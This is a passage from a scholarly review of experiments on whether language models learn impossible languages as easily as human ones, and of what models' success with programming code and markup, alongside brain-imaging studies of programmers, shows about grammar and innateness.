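Defenders of the test can reply that the adults learned the invented rules differently from the real ones, as the scans suggest. If so, accuracy is also the wrong measure for models. A closer comparison would be to test whether a model uses the same internal components to process real and invented rules.

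The test also depends on a yes-or-no judgment of whether a model has learned a language. Kallini and Potts note that a model only predicts text better or worse, and nothing in it marks the point at which it has "learned a language". They would rather treat human learning as a matter of degree too. The useful measure would then be how much more text or training a model needs for an impossible language than for a real one of similar complexity.

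## How easily models learn impossible languages

When Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, the experiment they linked to had used LSTMs. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained these networks on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, altered in one of three ways. Each alteration began at a random point in the sentence, which a special marker (shown here as #) indicated:

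- **Reversal.** The rest of the sentence ran backwards, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" could become "The man whose dog # apples likes barks".
- **Repetition.** A randomly chosen word appeared 23 times before the sentence resumed.
- **Swapped vocabulary.** Every later word gave way to a different one, according to a fixed random list.

The researchers then tested whether the networks could still match a verb to its subject across the altered stretch.

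| Training text | Correct verb form (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 79.3 | 2.5 |
| Reversal | 79.3 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 73.2 | 4.6 |
| Swapped vocabulary | 75.6 | 1.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But Mitchell and Bowers trained only a few networks of each kind, so they could easily have missed a real difference of several points. They also tested only one rule, and only at the end of training, so their results do not show whether the altered text took longer to learn.

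In a network trained on reversals, they also compared the weights that mattered for choosing a verb form in an ordinary sentence with those that mattered in its reversed version. The similarity was around 0.7, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Musso's brain scans suggested that people process real and invented rules differently, whereas this network used largely the same weights for both. Some of the overlap arose because each comparison used the same verb.

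### One English sentence, altered

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, carried out the first large test on transformers. They altered English by rules that move tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." has nine tokens, including the period. The table shows what the main rules do to it:

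| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle at random, differently each time | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Shuffle in a fixed order that depends on the sentence's length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Shuffle within groups of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Put every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reverse everything after a marker | He cleans his very messy books # . lf he |
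| Reverse the whole sentence | . lf he # books messy very his cleans He |
| Mark the verb's number four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books SG he lf . |
| Mark the verb's number four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf SG . |

The marker SG replaces the "-s" of "cleans", and a different marker is used for plural verbs, as in "They clean". Each group of rules had its own control. The control for the shuffles was ordinary English. The control for the reversals was English with the # marker added but nothing reversed, and the control for the counting rules was English with the number marker directly after the verb ("He clean SG his very messy bookshelf").

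Unlike the other rules, the random shuffle adds uncertainty that no learner could remove. If English allows only one of the six possible orders of three different words, shuffling them adds log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. The other rules are reversible, so someone who knew the rule could recover the English sentence. A perfect learner would therefore reach the same total uncertainty on the altered text as on the control. If a network does worse, the rule must be hard for it to learn or apply.

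### Large gaps and small ones

Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each version of the 100-million-word BabyLM collection. They did this five times for each language, with different starting weights each time. Each run lasted 3,000 training steps, or 10 to 12 passes over the text. During training, they measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences.

Clear differences appeared after about 500 steps. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then the shuffles within groups. Smaller groups were easier. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the differences between the counting languages and their control were "quite minimal".

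Kallini and colleagues present these results as graphs. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, applied the same kinds of rule to about 10 million words and give figures for GPT-2:

| Rule | Perplexity of control | Perplexity of altered language | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 23.24 | 42.73 | 84% |
| Fixed shuffle by length | 23.24 | 36.79 | 58% |
| Every other token first | 23.24 | 30.28 | 30% |
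| Marker four words after the verb | 24.26 | 32.14 | 32% |
| Marker four tokens after the verb | 24.26 | 26.22 | 8% |
| Reversal after a marker | 21.00 | 23.08 | 10% |
| Full reversal | 21.00 | 21.24 | 1% |

The two experiments agree on the large differences in difficulty but not on all the small ones. Jia and colleagues' GPT-2 had much more trouble with counting words than with the control, and it learned full reversal more easily than partial reversal, while Kallini and colleagues found the opposite. The order of difficulty among the easier languages therefore seems to depend on details of the experiment.

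### Surprise at a misplaced marker

A network can fail badly at a rule while its perplexity rises only slightly. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, one of which is the number marker, and a counting rule lowers the probability the network gives the marker from 1/2 to 1/8 but leaves its other predictions unchanged. This adds 2 bits, or 0.1 bits per token, so perplexity rises by a factor of 2^0.1, about 7%.

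Kallini and colleagues therefore measured surprisal at the marker. In the control language, a marker should follow "He clean", so its surprisal there should be low. If the marker is missing and "his" comes next, the surprisal of "his" should be high. The larger the difference, the more strongly the model predicts the marker in that position.

The control models had the lowest surprisal at the marker and the largest difference between the two continuations. The models trained on counting rules also learned where to expect the marker, but less well. They did better when they had to count tokens than when they had to count words, which makes sense for networks that receive text as tokens. People have no reason to find tokens easier to count, so this difference is not humanlike.

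### How the networks track the subject

Kallini and colleagues then examined how the models chose between the singular and plural markers. They copied the vector at one position and layer from an opening with a plural subject into the same opening with a singular subject, and checked whether the model now favored the plural marker.

In all three kinds of model, the information about number was at the subject up to about the third layer, and at the last token before the marker in later layers. The control models reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 steps, earlier than the others.

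Kallini and colleagues conclude that the networks develop natural solutions even to unnatural rules. The experiment supports this for agreement, but it does not show how the networks count. The marker belongs in the same place whether the subject is singular or plural, so swapping the subject's number cannot show how the model detects that four words have passed. A critic of the models could also use the result against them, arguing that people treat counting rules as puzzles, while the networks handle them with the same mechanism as ordinary agreement.

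### A counting rule needs a phrase rule to compete with

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) objects to the comparison between the counting languages and their control. The marker is next to the verb in the control but four words or tokens away in the counting languages, so the difference in difficulty could come from distance rather than counting.

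Linguists do not find it remarkable that languages have rules linking neighboring words. What they find striking is that when a rule links words that are apart, it refers to phrases and never to a number of words. To test whether a model shares this preference, researchers would need to compare two rules that both separate the marker from the verb. Hunter proposes putting the marker after the verb's object:

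| Count four words from the verb | Go to the end of the object |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee SG | He clean the bookshelf SG with glee |
| He clean it with a big SG red broom | He clean it SG with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is SG messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy SG |

In his other proposal, the marker stays next to the verb in the phrase-based language and comes four words after the subject in the counting language. The first language would have "He always clean SG his messy bookshelf" where the second has "He always clean his messy SG bookshelf". This pair is easier to construct because it does not require deciding what counts as the verb's object, but Hunter acknowledges a weakness. The marker always follows a verb in the first language but can follow many kinds of words in the second, so its position is more predictable in the first for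 a reason unrelated to phrases.

Hunter argues only that the control Kallini and colleagues used does not show whether transformers would pass such a test. The objection is convincing for the counting rules, which linguists care about most. It does not affect the shuffles, where the control is English itself, with its phrases intact. Kallini and Potts (2025) welcome Hunter's pairs as candidates for new experiments.

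### Random and complicated languages

Bowers and Mitchell raise a different objection in their 2025 commentary, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. The hardest language for GPT-2 was the random shuffle, which has no word-order rule to learn. The next hardest were the fixed shuffles, which use a different order for every sentence length, so the network had to learn many arbitrary orders instead of one. Both should be hard to learn whatever biases the network has. Bowers and Mitchell add that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, including a version of the partial reversal from their own earlier experiment.

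Futrell and Mahowald reply that this misdescribes the results, because every impossible language was harder to learn than its control. They also say that Kallini and colleagues never concluded that learners need no bias, and instead attributed the gap to biases that suit language, whether or not those biases are specific to it.

Futrell and Mahowald are right about the direction of the differences, and Bowers and Mitchell are right about the size of some of them. But complexity does not explain all of the large differences. The rule "put every other token first" is very simple, reversible, and applies to sentences of every length, yet it raised GPT-2's perplexity by 30% in Jia and colleagues' experiment. It separates neighboring words, so the result fits the preference for information locality that Someya and colleagues found. Shuffling within groups is also simple, and it gets harder to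 learn as the groups get larger and neighbors end up farther apart.

So GPT-2 has a bias that favors English over some orderly alternatives, which refutes the claim that these models learn everything with equal ease. But it doesn't show that they share the human bias, if there is one, against rules that involve counting.

### The same test in twelve languages

All of this evidence came from English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 12 languages from four families, including Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They collected about a million sentences (about 10 million words in English) that had translations in all 12, so the content was the same in every language. For each language they trained GPT-2 small on the original and on nine altered versions, with three sets of starting weights. The alterations were fixed shuffles of whole sentences, shuffles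 within groups of two to ten tokens, the every-other-token rule and full reversal.

In 11 of the 12 languages, the original had a lower average perplexity than all nine altered versions every time the researchers measured it. The exception was Italian, where the version that swapped each pair of neighboring tokens had a slightly lower perplexity than the original, but the difference was not significant. For some languages, especially French, Italian and Portuguese, the original's advantage became small or insignificant as training continued.

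Yang and colleagues also found that some real languages were harder to learn than some impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate real languages from impossible ones by their perplexities during training, and it scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

### Nine languages and no systematic difference

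Ziv and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine languages from seven branches, such as Romance and Semitic, and reached the opposite conclusion. They used six alterations:

- shuffling the whole sentence in an order fixed by its length
- swapping each pair of neighboring words
- reversing the whole sentence
- reversing everything after a marker
- swapping the first and third words
- moving a marker from just after each verb to three words later

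This gave 54 pairs of a real language and an altered one. The real language had the lower average perplexity during training in 28 of them. If each pair were a coin toss, a result at least this far from an even split would occur 89% of the time. In most pairs, the two learning curves were almost identical.

In eight of nine cases, models learned the real language more easily than the version with neighboring words swapped. But the real language was easier than the fully reversed version in only two of nine cases, and easier than the version with the first and third words exchanged in only two. Subtracting these results from the totals leaves the real language easier in 16 of the other 27 comparisons.

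Ziv and colleagues then found that GPT-2's perplexity differed much more from one language to another than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other languages. They conclude that GPT-2 does not separate possible languages from impossible ones.

### Why the results disagree

The three experiments used nearly the same network, so the explanation probably lies in the text, the tokens or the training:

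| | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | 12 | 9 |
| Text for each language | About 100 million words of mixed English | About 10 million words of subtitles, talks, web pages and the Bible | 90 million tokens of Wikipedia |
| What the rules move | Tokens, including pieces of words | Tokens, including pieces of words | Whole words |
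| Warm-up | First 300 of 3,000 steps | First 120 of 1,200 steps | None |
| Training runs per version | 5 | 3 | Apparently 1 |

Ziv and colleagues seem to have run each experiment only once. They report about 81 hours of computing at about an hour per experiment, and nine languages, each with six altered versions and three controls, make 81 experiments. With one run each, chance could decide which of two nearly identical curves is lower.

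The amount of text is an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues repeated the English experiment with a tenth of the text and got the same ranking of languages.

The choice of units could matter more, because a rule that moves pieces of words breaks words apart. If "bookshelf" is split into "books", "he" and "lf", the first two pieces make "lf" very predictable in ordinary English, and a shuffle that scatters them destroys that information. Some of the large gaps that Kallini and Yang found may therefore come from broken words rather than broken phrases. Ziv and colleagues, whose rules kept words whole, do not expect their tokenizer to affect comparisons within a language, but a tokenizer could affect them when a rule moves pieces of words.

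Their models also trained without a warm-up, an initial period of smaller adjustments to the weights. Kallini and colleagues found the same ranking with two longer warm-ups, but they didn't try training without one. If omitting it made the models worse at the real languages, it may have reduced those languages' advantage over the impossible ones.

Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices could have changed the results. They argue, reasonably, that a sound method should still work when researchers change a technical setting. No experiment has changed the settings one at a time, so nobody yet knows which one is responsible.

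The 54-pair total also makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because it gives exchanging two words at the start of a sentence the same weight as shuffling the entire sentence. The exchange leaves almost everything else in place, so the two curves should nearly coincide, and it is unsurprising if the altered language's curve is sometimes lower. The two teams agree about swapping neighboring words, one of the rules they both tested. The real language was easier in 11 of Yang's 12 languages and eight of Ziv's nine. The teams disagree most clearly about full reversal, where Yang and colleagues found the original easier in every language.

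### Implausible word orders and text read backwards

Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, tested languages closer to real ones by altering English and Japanese to go against common tendencies in word order. Models learned the implausible versions more slowly, but on some measures they eventually did about as well. Bowers and Mitchell highlight Xu and colleagues' own caveat that the altered text may contain more errors than the original, which could explain some or all of the difference.

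Yang and colleagues also tested word orders within noun phrases. In English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese, they created five versions of the text, each with a different fixed order for phrases like "the three fantastically interesting books". Two of the orders, including "books three the fantastically interesting", do not occur in any known language. All five versions had lower perplexities than the original, although the difference was significant only in English. This is probably because a fixed order removes exceptions that make real languages harder to predict. English normally puts the number before the adjective, for example, but it also allows "a beautiful five days".

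A second measure gave a different result. Yang and colleagues paired original sentences with altered ones and checked how often each model preferred the order it was trained on. If a model trained on real English prefers the original in 95% of pairs, for example, and one trained on the altered version prefers the altered order in 85%, the 10-point difference favors the real language. For the two orders found in no known language, the difference favored the real language in all four cases. The evidence for a human-like preference therefore depends on the measure. These orders are also at most implausible, so a model that learned them easily would not have learned anything that children cannot.

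Full reversal may not be a good example of an impossible language either. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), whom Bowers and Mitchell cite, reported that language models performed equally well on scientific text written forwards and backwards. That fits the small gap that Kallini and colleagues found. But reversing a sentence keeps neighboring words together and phrases intact. "His very messy books" becomes "books messy very his", which is still one phrase. Kallini and colleagues mention that the syntax of a reversed language might look plausible, although a pronoun would often come before the name it refers to. Success with reversed text shows that transformers have little preference for one direction. Chomsky's side has better evidence in models' success with counting rules or partial reversal, because those rules ignore phrases.

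### Larger models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the gaps shrink in larger models. Jia and colleagues further trained versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on the altered text, after the models had already been trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens, respectively. A marker four words after the verb raised perplexity by 32% in GPT-2, 13% in a Llama model with 3 billion weights and about 1% in a Qwen model with 14 billion. Partial reversal raised it by 10%, 7% and 3% in the same models. The fixed shuffle still raised perplexity 17% above English in the largest Qwen model.

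The random shuffle was an exception to this pattern. Among the Qwen models, its gap grew from 34% in the smallest to 39% in the largest. Jia and colleagues argue that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, and that only the random shuffle destroys meaning. A simpler explanation is that a larger model can work out a reversible rule, while no model can predict a random order.

These results support Chomsky's second premise for capable models, at least for counting and partial reversal. But Llama and Qwen had already learned English before they were trained on the altered versions, so their task was closer to that of the German adults who learned Musso's invented Italian than to an infant's. Model size also explains only part of the change. Within the Qwen family, whose models had the same amount of earlier training, increasing the size from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights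 reduced the gap for the counted marker only from 2.2% to 1.2%. The largest drops came between GPT-2 and models with far more previous training.

### Recognizing sentences and producing them

Using a language involves both speaking and understanding it, and perplexity mostly reflects prediction. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, tested the two abilities separately in GPT-2-style models trained on altered versions of English. They measured sensitivity to grammar with the minimal pairs of BLiMP. Performance declined only gradually as the languages became stranger, and the decline depended on how much a language disrupted information locality.

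The models did much worse when they had to write their own sentences. They produced substantially fewer good ones than models of ordinary English, and the problem showed up at longer lengths. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that this could explain why such languages do not exist, because a community might understand an impossible language fairly well but fail to produce it reliably enough to pass it on.

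Small error rates can have large effects over generations. Suppose children copy what they hear, and each generation correctly places 90% of the markers that the previous generation placed correctly. After ten generations, only about 35% of the markers (0.9¹⁰) would be in the right place. If each generation kept 99% instead, about 90% would be. Ziv and colleagues also recommend studying learning across generations, since repeated transmission could turn a slight preference into a strong pattern.

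One difficulty with the suggestion is that the failures affected longer sentences, while most of what children hear is short. Sentences in Yang and Bisazza's child-like text averaged seven words. A language could survive through its short sentences even if its speakers garbled the long ones. Children also do not simply copy errors. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues cite research in which learners made inconsistent language more regular. This tendency might preserve a simple counting rule or replace it with one based on phrases, and the models do not show which.

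People and GPT-2 also produce sentences differently. A speaker usually has something to say before starting, while GPT-2 chooses each token based on the ones before it. In a language that shuffles all the words in each sentence, the correct first word depends on how long the sentence will be, which is awkward to settle one token at a time. Researchers could test the proposal by training a series of models, each on the previous model's output, and comparing how quickly real and impossible languages change.

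Even if the proposal is right, it differs from Chomsky's explanation. Hunter stresses that generative linguists think no child would develop a count-based language, not that such languages would die out because children failed to keep them going. Such a failure of transmission could explain the absence of impossible languages without any innate constraint specific to language.

### Whether perplexity measures ease of learning

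Most of these conclusions rest on perplexity, which depends on how the text is split into tokens as well as on how well the model predicts it. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. If one tokenizer splits it into 10 tokens, the perplexity is 2⁶, or 64. If the other splits it into 15, the perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. The models predict the sentence equally well, but one has four times the perplexity of the other. This is a reason not to conclude much from Russian having a higher perplexity than shuffled English, or from comparisons across GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. Comparing each language with its own altered version is safer, if the alteration is reversible and both versions have the same number of tokens.

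Perplexity also reflects both how hard a language is to learn and how predictable it is once learned. As with the fixed-order noun phrases, a language with fewer exceptions can have a lower perplexity without being easier to learn. A single score at the end of training does not show how long the model took to learn, so an altered language could get the same score as the original even if the model needed twice as many steps to reach it.

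A better measure would be how much text a model needs to reach a given accuracy on the altered rule itself. The surprisal test at the number marker comes close, because Kallini and colleagues repeated it throughout training. The test showed a consistent preference for the control, whereas perplexity showed almost none. Hunter's objection applies to the surprisal comparison too.

### Kallini and Potts's research program

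Kallini and Potts propose a four-phase research cycle instead of treating impossible languages as a test that models pass or fail. Researchers would first collect clear cases of possible and impossible languages, then train models on matched pairs of them. Next, they would study the biases behind the results and state how each might correspond to something in people. Finally, they would change the models to separate the two kinds of language better and test them again.

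One change they suggest is to weaken a transformer's almost perfect memory for earlier words, which might make it prefer local patterns more strongly. It would be informative to test such a network on Hunter's pairs. If it readily learned to put a marker after the object but struggled to put it four words after the verb, a general memory limit would be enough to produce the preference that linguists attribute to universal grammar. If only networks with built-in phrase structure behaved this way, the case for a more specific constraint would be stronger.

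The program cannot settle which languages children can acquire. Kallini and Potts hope that models will provide evidence about doubtful cases once researchers have more confidence in the models. But researchers would have adjusted those models to reject languages that linguists already considered impossible. If the linguists were wrong, the models could reproduce their mistake. Researchers would still need independent evidence from people, such as more experiments on how children handle counting rules, to determine whether the linguists were right.

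## What success on programming code and markup shows

Language models also learn Python, a programming language, and HTML, the markup language for web pages, the same way they learn English, by predicting the next token. Linguists disagree about what kind of grammar English has, but the designers of a programming language write down an exact grammar for its syntax. This makes code a good test of what a model's success with a language can show about that language.

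### Written grammars and nesting

The notation for these grammars came partly from linguistics. According to Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, the IBM computer scientist John Backus took inspiration from Chomsky's phrase structure grammars when he devised a way to describe programming languages. A short grammar for conditional statements looks like this:

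```
statement → if expression then statement
statement → if expression then statement else statement
statement → any other kind of statement
```

Because "statement" appears on both sides of the arrow, one conditional can contain another, to any depth. For example, the rules allow "if it rains then if it is cold then wear a coat else wear a shirt". They also allow two ways of building it:

- Begin with the rule that has no "else" and put a complete if-then-else inside it. "Else" then belongs to "if it is cold", and the shirt is for warm rain.
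- Begin with the rule that has an "else" and put a short conditional inside it. "Else" then belongs to "if it rains", and the shirt is for dry days.

Veres explains that Chomsky's grammars had to handle the ambiguities of natural language, and that Backus's notation inherited this property, which programmers do not want. Python avoids the problem by using indentation to show what belongs together:

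```
if raining:
    if cold:
        print("coat")
    else:
        print("umbrella")
else:
    print("shirt")
```

The last "else" belongs to the first "if", although the other "if" is closer. HTML marks its nesting with labels called tags:

```
<ul>
  <li>Milk</li>
  <li>Bread <em>(brown)</em></li>
</ul>
```

Here `<ul>` opens a list, `<li>` an item, and `<em>` emphasized text. The same label with a slash closes each one. After the word "(brown)", three tags are open, and they have to close in reverse order.

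English relative clauses nest in a similar way. In "The man who is tall is in the room", the relative clause "who is tall" interrupts the main clause. The second "is" has to agree with "the man" however long the interruption, much as `</ul>` has to match `<ul>`. But English has no closing tag, so a listener has to work out where the relative clause ends.

*Contribution of the language network to the comprehension of Python programming code* (2024) also points out that code has no clear counterparts to nouns and verbs and no grammatical relations such as subject and direct object. Code and markup share nesting with English, but not all of its grammar.

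### Veres's argument

Csaba Veres, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, uses code against the claim that neural networks have made symbolic grammars unnecessary. The argument is an indirect proof, which assumes a claim and derives something absurd from it:

1. Suppose that the success of neural networks with natural language shows that natural language has no symbolic grammar.
2. Neural networks also succeed with code.
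3. By the same reasoning, code has no symbolic grammar.
4. But code does have one, because its designers wrote it.
5. So the success of neural networks does not show that natural language has no symbolic grammar.

When Veres wrote, the evidence for the second step was mostly about syntax. On one set of introductory programming problems from 2021, no model passed more than 15% of the test cases, but only about 3% of the solutions from GPT-Neo, one of those models, failed because of syntax errors. Older recurrent networks had already produced well-formed C code and XML, a stricter relative of HTML. One of them made a mistake in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific papers, when it opened a block labeled "proof" and closed it 13 lines later with the label "lemma". The network had learned to close blocks but had lost track of which kind it had opened, rather like a speaker who makes a verb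 agree with the wrong noun.

Veres concluded that the models' grasp of what code does was "either absent or very limited". That is no longer true. Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the second step is much stronger than it was in 2022.

The argument also depends on what happens inside a network. Veres uses a distinction that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince drew in the 1980s. An implementational network carries out the rules of a grammar in its artificial neurons, as a calculator carries out the rules of arithmetic in its circuits. In an eliminative network, nothing corresponds to those rules. Veres thinks today's models are eliminative, but does not show that they learn code without learning its grammar.

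Even if Veres is wrong about this, nobody can infer from fluent output alone that English has no grammar. If a network does implement Python's grammar, its success is no evidence that Python lacks one. If it doesn't, its success shows that a system without a grammar can master a language that has one.

This has no bearing on whether grammar is innate. Nobody is born knowing Python's grammar, so a language can have exact, nested rules that every learner has to acquire from experience. Piantadosi's argument about innateness is compatible with English having a symbolic grammar, because it concerns only how a learner could acquire that grammar. Futrell and Mahowald think the models weaken the case for innate hard limits, but they also hold that linguistic structure is real. They compare it to beliefs and desires, which help us explain what people do even if nobody can locate them in the brain.

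Learning a programming language is not a good model of how children learn their first language, though. Students of Python have textbooks and teachers, and the computer rejects an ungrammatical program, often identifying the line with the error. Children rarely get this kind of correction.

### Objections to the comparison with code

A grammar can define a language without describing how its users produce or understand it. Many people write HTML by copying a page and changing the words, without ever having read the rules. Someone who believes that people speak without using symbolic rules can therefore accept that Python has a written grammar and still hold that programmers and networks don't use it. On that view, the third step of Veres's argument does not follow, because the original claim was about a language's users, not its definition.

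This objection is serious because English has no official definition apart from its speakers. When generative linguists attribute a grammar to English, they mean knowledge that speakers have. But code still supports a narrower version of Veres's conclusion. Before a computer runs a Python program, a program called a parser applies Python's written grammar to it. A language model can produce the same Python program without being given those rules. Two systems can therefore handle the same language by different means, so their success does not show which of them an English speaker resembles.

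A transformer's success with code does not clearly show that its biases are general rather than specific to language. The people who designed programming languages already had language, and they borrowed words such as "if" and "return" along with the idea of nested phrases. A network with a hidden bias toward human language might therefore do well on code. Success at predicting the shapes of proteins is better evidence of generality, because people did not design proteins.

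Collections of code also contain a lot of English, in comments and variable names. Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, had learned from ordinary text before it trained on 159 gigabytes of code. It solved 28.8% of 164 test problems at the first attempt, while a version of GPT-3 without the additional training solved none, so English alone was not enough. But this doesn't show how well Codex would have done without English. A cleaner experiment would train a network from scratch on code with no comments and with meaningless variable names.

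### The epicycle objection

Critics have argued instead that if the same kind of network can learn English, Python, HTML and perhaps languages that no child could learn, its success with English may show nothing about English in particular. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this objection to Chomsky, Moro and others, and compare it to the problem with epicycles in ancient astronomy.

Ptolemy placed the Earth at the center of the universe and described each planet as moving on a small circle, or epicycle, whose own center moved around a larger one. With enough circles, such a system can approximate any path. Even a straight line is possible. Take two circular motions of radius r that turn at the same speed ω in opposite directions, and add them together:

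- Horizontal position: r cos ωt + r cos ωt = 2r cos ωt
- Vertical position: r sin ωt − r sin ωt = 0

Two circular motions can combine to move a point back and forth along a straight line. So even if a set of circles fits a planet's path, that is no evidence that the planet moves on circles. Veres makes a similar point about neural networks, calling them "universal mimics" and citing a proof that transformers can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, over a limited range of inputs.

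One part of Futrell and Mahowald's reply is that what a network can represent differs from what it tends to learn. The experiments on impossible languages and on sensitivity showed that transformers tend to learn some patterns over others that they could also represent, and several of these biases suit human languages. An astronomer who adds circles until the path fits has no comparable bias toward the paths that planets actually take.

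They also argue that hard problems have few good solutions, an idea that Cao and Yamins (2021) call the Contravariance Principle. There are scores of ways to sort a list of numbers, so two programs that both sort correctly may have little else in common. Recognizing objects is much harder, because a system has to be fast, reliable and able to cope with changes in light. When engineers trained a network called AlexNet to classify images, its early layers came to detect edges, as cells early in the visual system do, and researchers found that later layers resembled later stages of visual processing in the primate brain. Futrell and Mahowald expect some similar convergence for language, which also imposes many demands at once.

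The example from vision makes this expectation reasonable, but the principle depends on the two systems facing the same problem. A child learns from far less language than a transformer and has a more limited memory, which might lead to a different solution. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that the evidence for convergence is less clear for language than for vision, and that researchers still dispute how closely networks resemble human vision.

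The epicycle objection works best against the idea that a language model is itself a theory of human language. It is much weaker against the argument about innateness, which requires only one learner that acquires English from the input a child gets, whether or not that learner explains how children do it.

### Shared and separate components

Veres suggests, as the simplest hypothesis, that models handle natural language and code through the same mechanisms. But Chemla and Nefdt's point about separate parts applies here too. A large network could contain one part for English and another for code, with a switch that sends each input to the right one. They think performance alone cannot rule this out, in models or in people.

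Researchers can test the idea by changing the inside of a network. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied two models from Meta's Llama family, Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion weights, and CodeLlama, a 7-billion-weight model with extra training on code. They gave each model English Wikipedia articles and files in 11 programming and markup languages, including HTML, and recorded how often each artificial neuron was active.

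They then used entropy to measure how evenly each neuron's activity was spread over the 12 languages. Entropy is 0 bits for a neuron active in only one language and log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, for one equally active in all of them. Neurons with low entropy may be specific to a language. To test this, the researchers switched off about 400 of them at a time for each language and measured the change in perplexity.

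In Llama 3.1, switching off the neurons for one language mostly affected that language. The researchers could separate English from code in both models, but when they varied the number of neurons, they could not clearly separate several languages, including Java, C# and HTML, from the rest. In CodeLlama, they found that only English had neurons that mattered much more to it than to the other languages. Programming and markup languages therefore seem to share more of the network with each other than with English.

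A different method showed more overlap. Kargaran and colleagues had the models translate short programs from one programming language to another, and recorded the word that each intermediate layer would have predicted if the network had stopped there. When a model translated a loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots, these predictions included "range", "interval" and "until". Across the translations, English words were the most common intermediate predictions, even though neither the input nor the output was English prose. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because many programming keywords are English words.

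These results are evidence against the model switching between two completely separate networks for code and human language, and also against a single mechanism that treats both alike. They do not show whether the models handle nesting the same way in code and human language. A neuron specific to English might be involved in vocabulary, and an intermediate word like "range" reflects meaning more than grammar. To test for shared grammar, researchers could find the components that connect a verb with its subject across a relative clause and check whether disabling them also makes the model mismatch HTML tags.

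### What happens in the brain when people read code

Neuroscientists have tested whether people who program use the same parts of the brain for code as for human language. The language network, a set of regions mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly to sentences. The multiple demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides, becomes active in many kinds of demanding task, including memory exercises and logic.

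For *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned 24 adults who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures instead of text. In each trial, participants read either a short program or an English description of an equivalent problem and predicted the result. This design helps separate reading code from solving the problem it describes. The researchers also used separate tasks to locate both networks in each participant, because the networks' exact positions vary from person to person.

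The multiple demand network responded more strongly to code than to the English versions, in both programming languages, while the language network responded more strongly to the English. The language network responded no more to ScratchJr than to nonsense words. It responded somewhat more to Python, but replacing English variable names with Japanese ones made no difference, even for participants who knew no Japanese. Ivanova and colleagues think the response to Python came mainly from the content of the problems.

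In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020), fifteen expert programmers read real Python functions and memorized scrambled ones that contained the same words and symbols. The brain regions that responded more to real code overlapped most with those that the same people used for formal logic, and less with those for mathematics or language. The overlap with language exceeded chance in only half of the participants. But people whose language activity was more concentrated in the left hemisphere also tended to have more left-sided activity for code, so the two may be partly related.

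A sample of fifteen is small, and in remarks published with *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, the journal's editors wrote that this would have seriously worried them if the paper had stood alone. They were reassured because the two teams used different control tasks and still agreed about the language network.

Later analyses complicate these results, because a brain region with a low overall response can still carry information in its pattern of activity. In the 2024 paper on the language network, a classifier trained on the scans of the 15 experts could tell from activity patterns in the temporal part of the network whether a person was reading a "for" loop, which repeats an action, or an "if" conditional. Follow-up tests indicated that it was not just detecting the words "for" and "if". The response to code also peaked earlier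 in that part of the network than in the regions for reasoning. Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Language as "assistive technology" for programming*, repeated the finding with 30 students who had taken one semester of Python. They propose that the language network forms a quick gist of a program, which the reasoning regions then work through in detail.

This account is plausible, but a classifier's success shows only that the information is present, not that the brain uses it to understand the program. Each function the experts read contained only one loop or one conditional, so the classifier's success also does not show that the language network handles the kind of nesting that code shares with English.

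Brain scans show that adults can read code, which has nested, rule-governed structure, while relying mainly on regions that also serve other kinds of thinking. Handling such structure therefore does not seem to require a system used only for language. But the language network responds much less to code than to English, even when the two describe the same problem. A defender of an innate faculty could take this as a sign that the network evolved for language.

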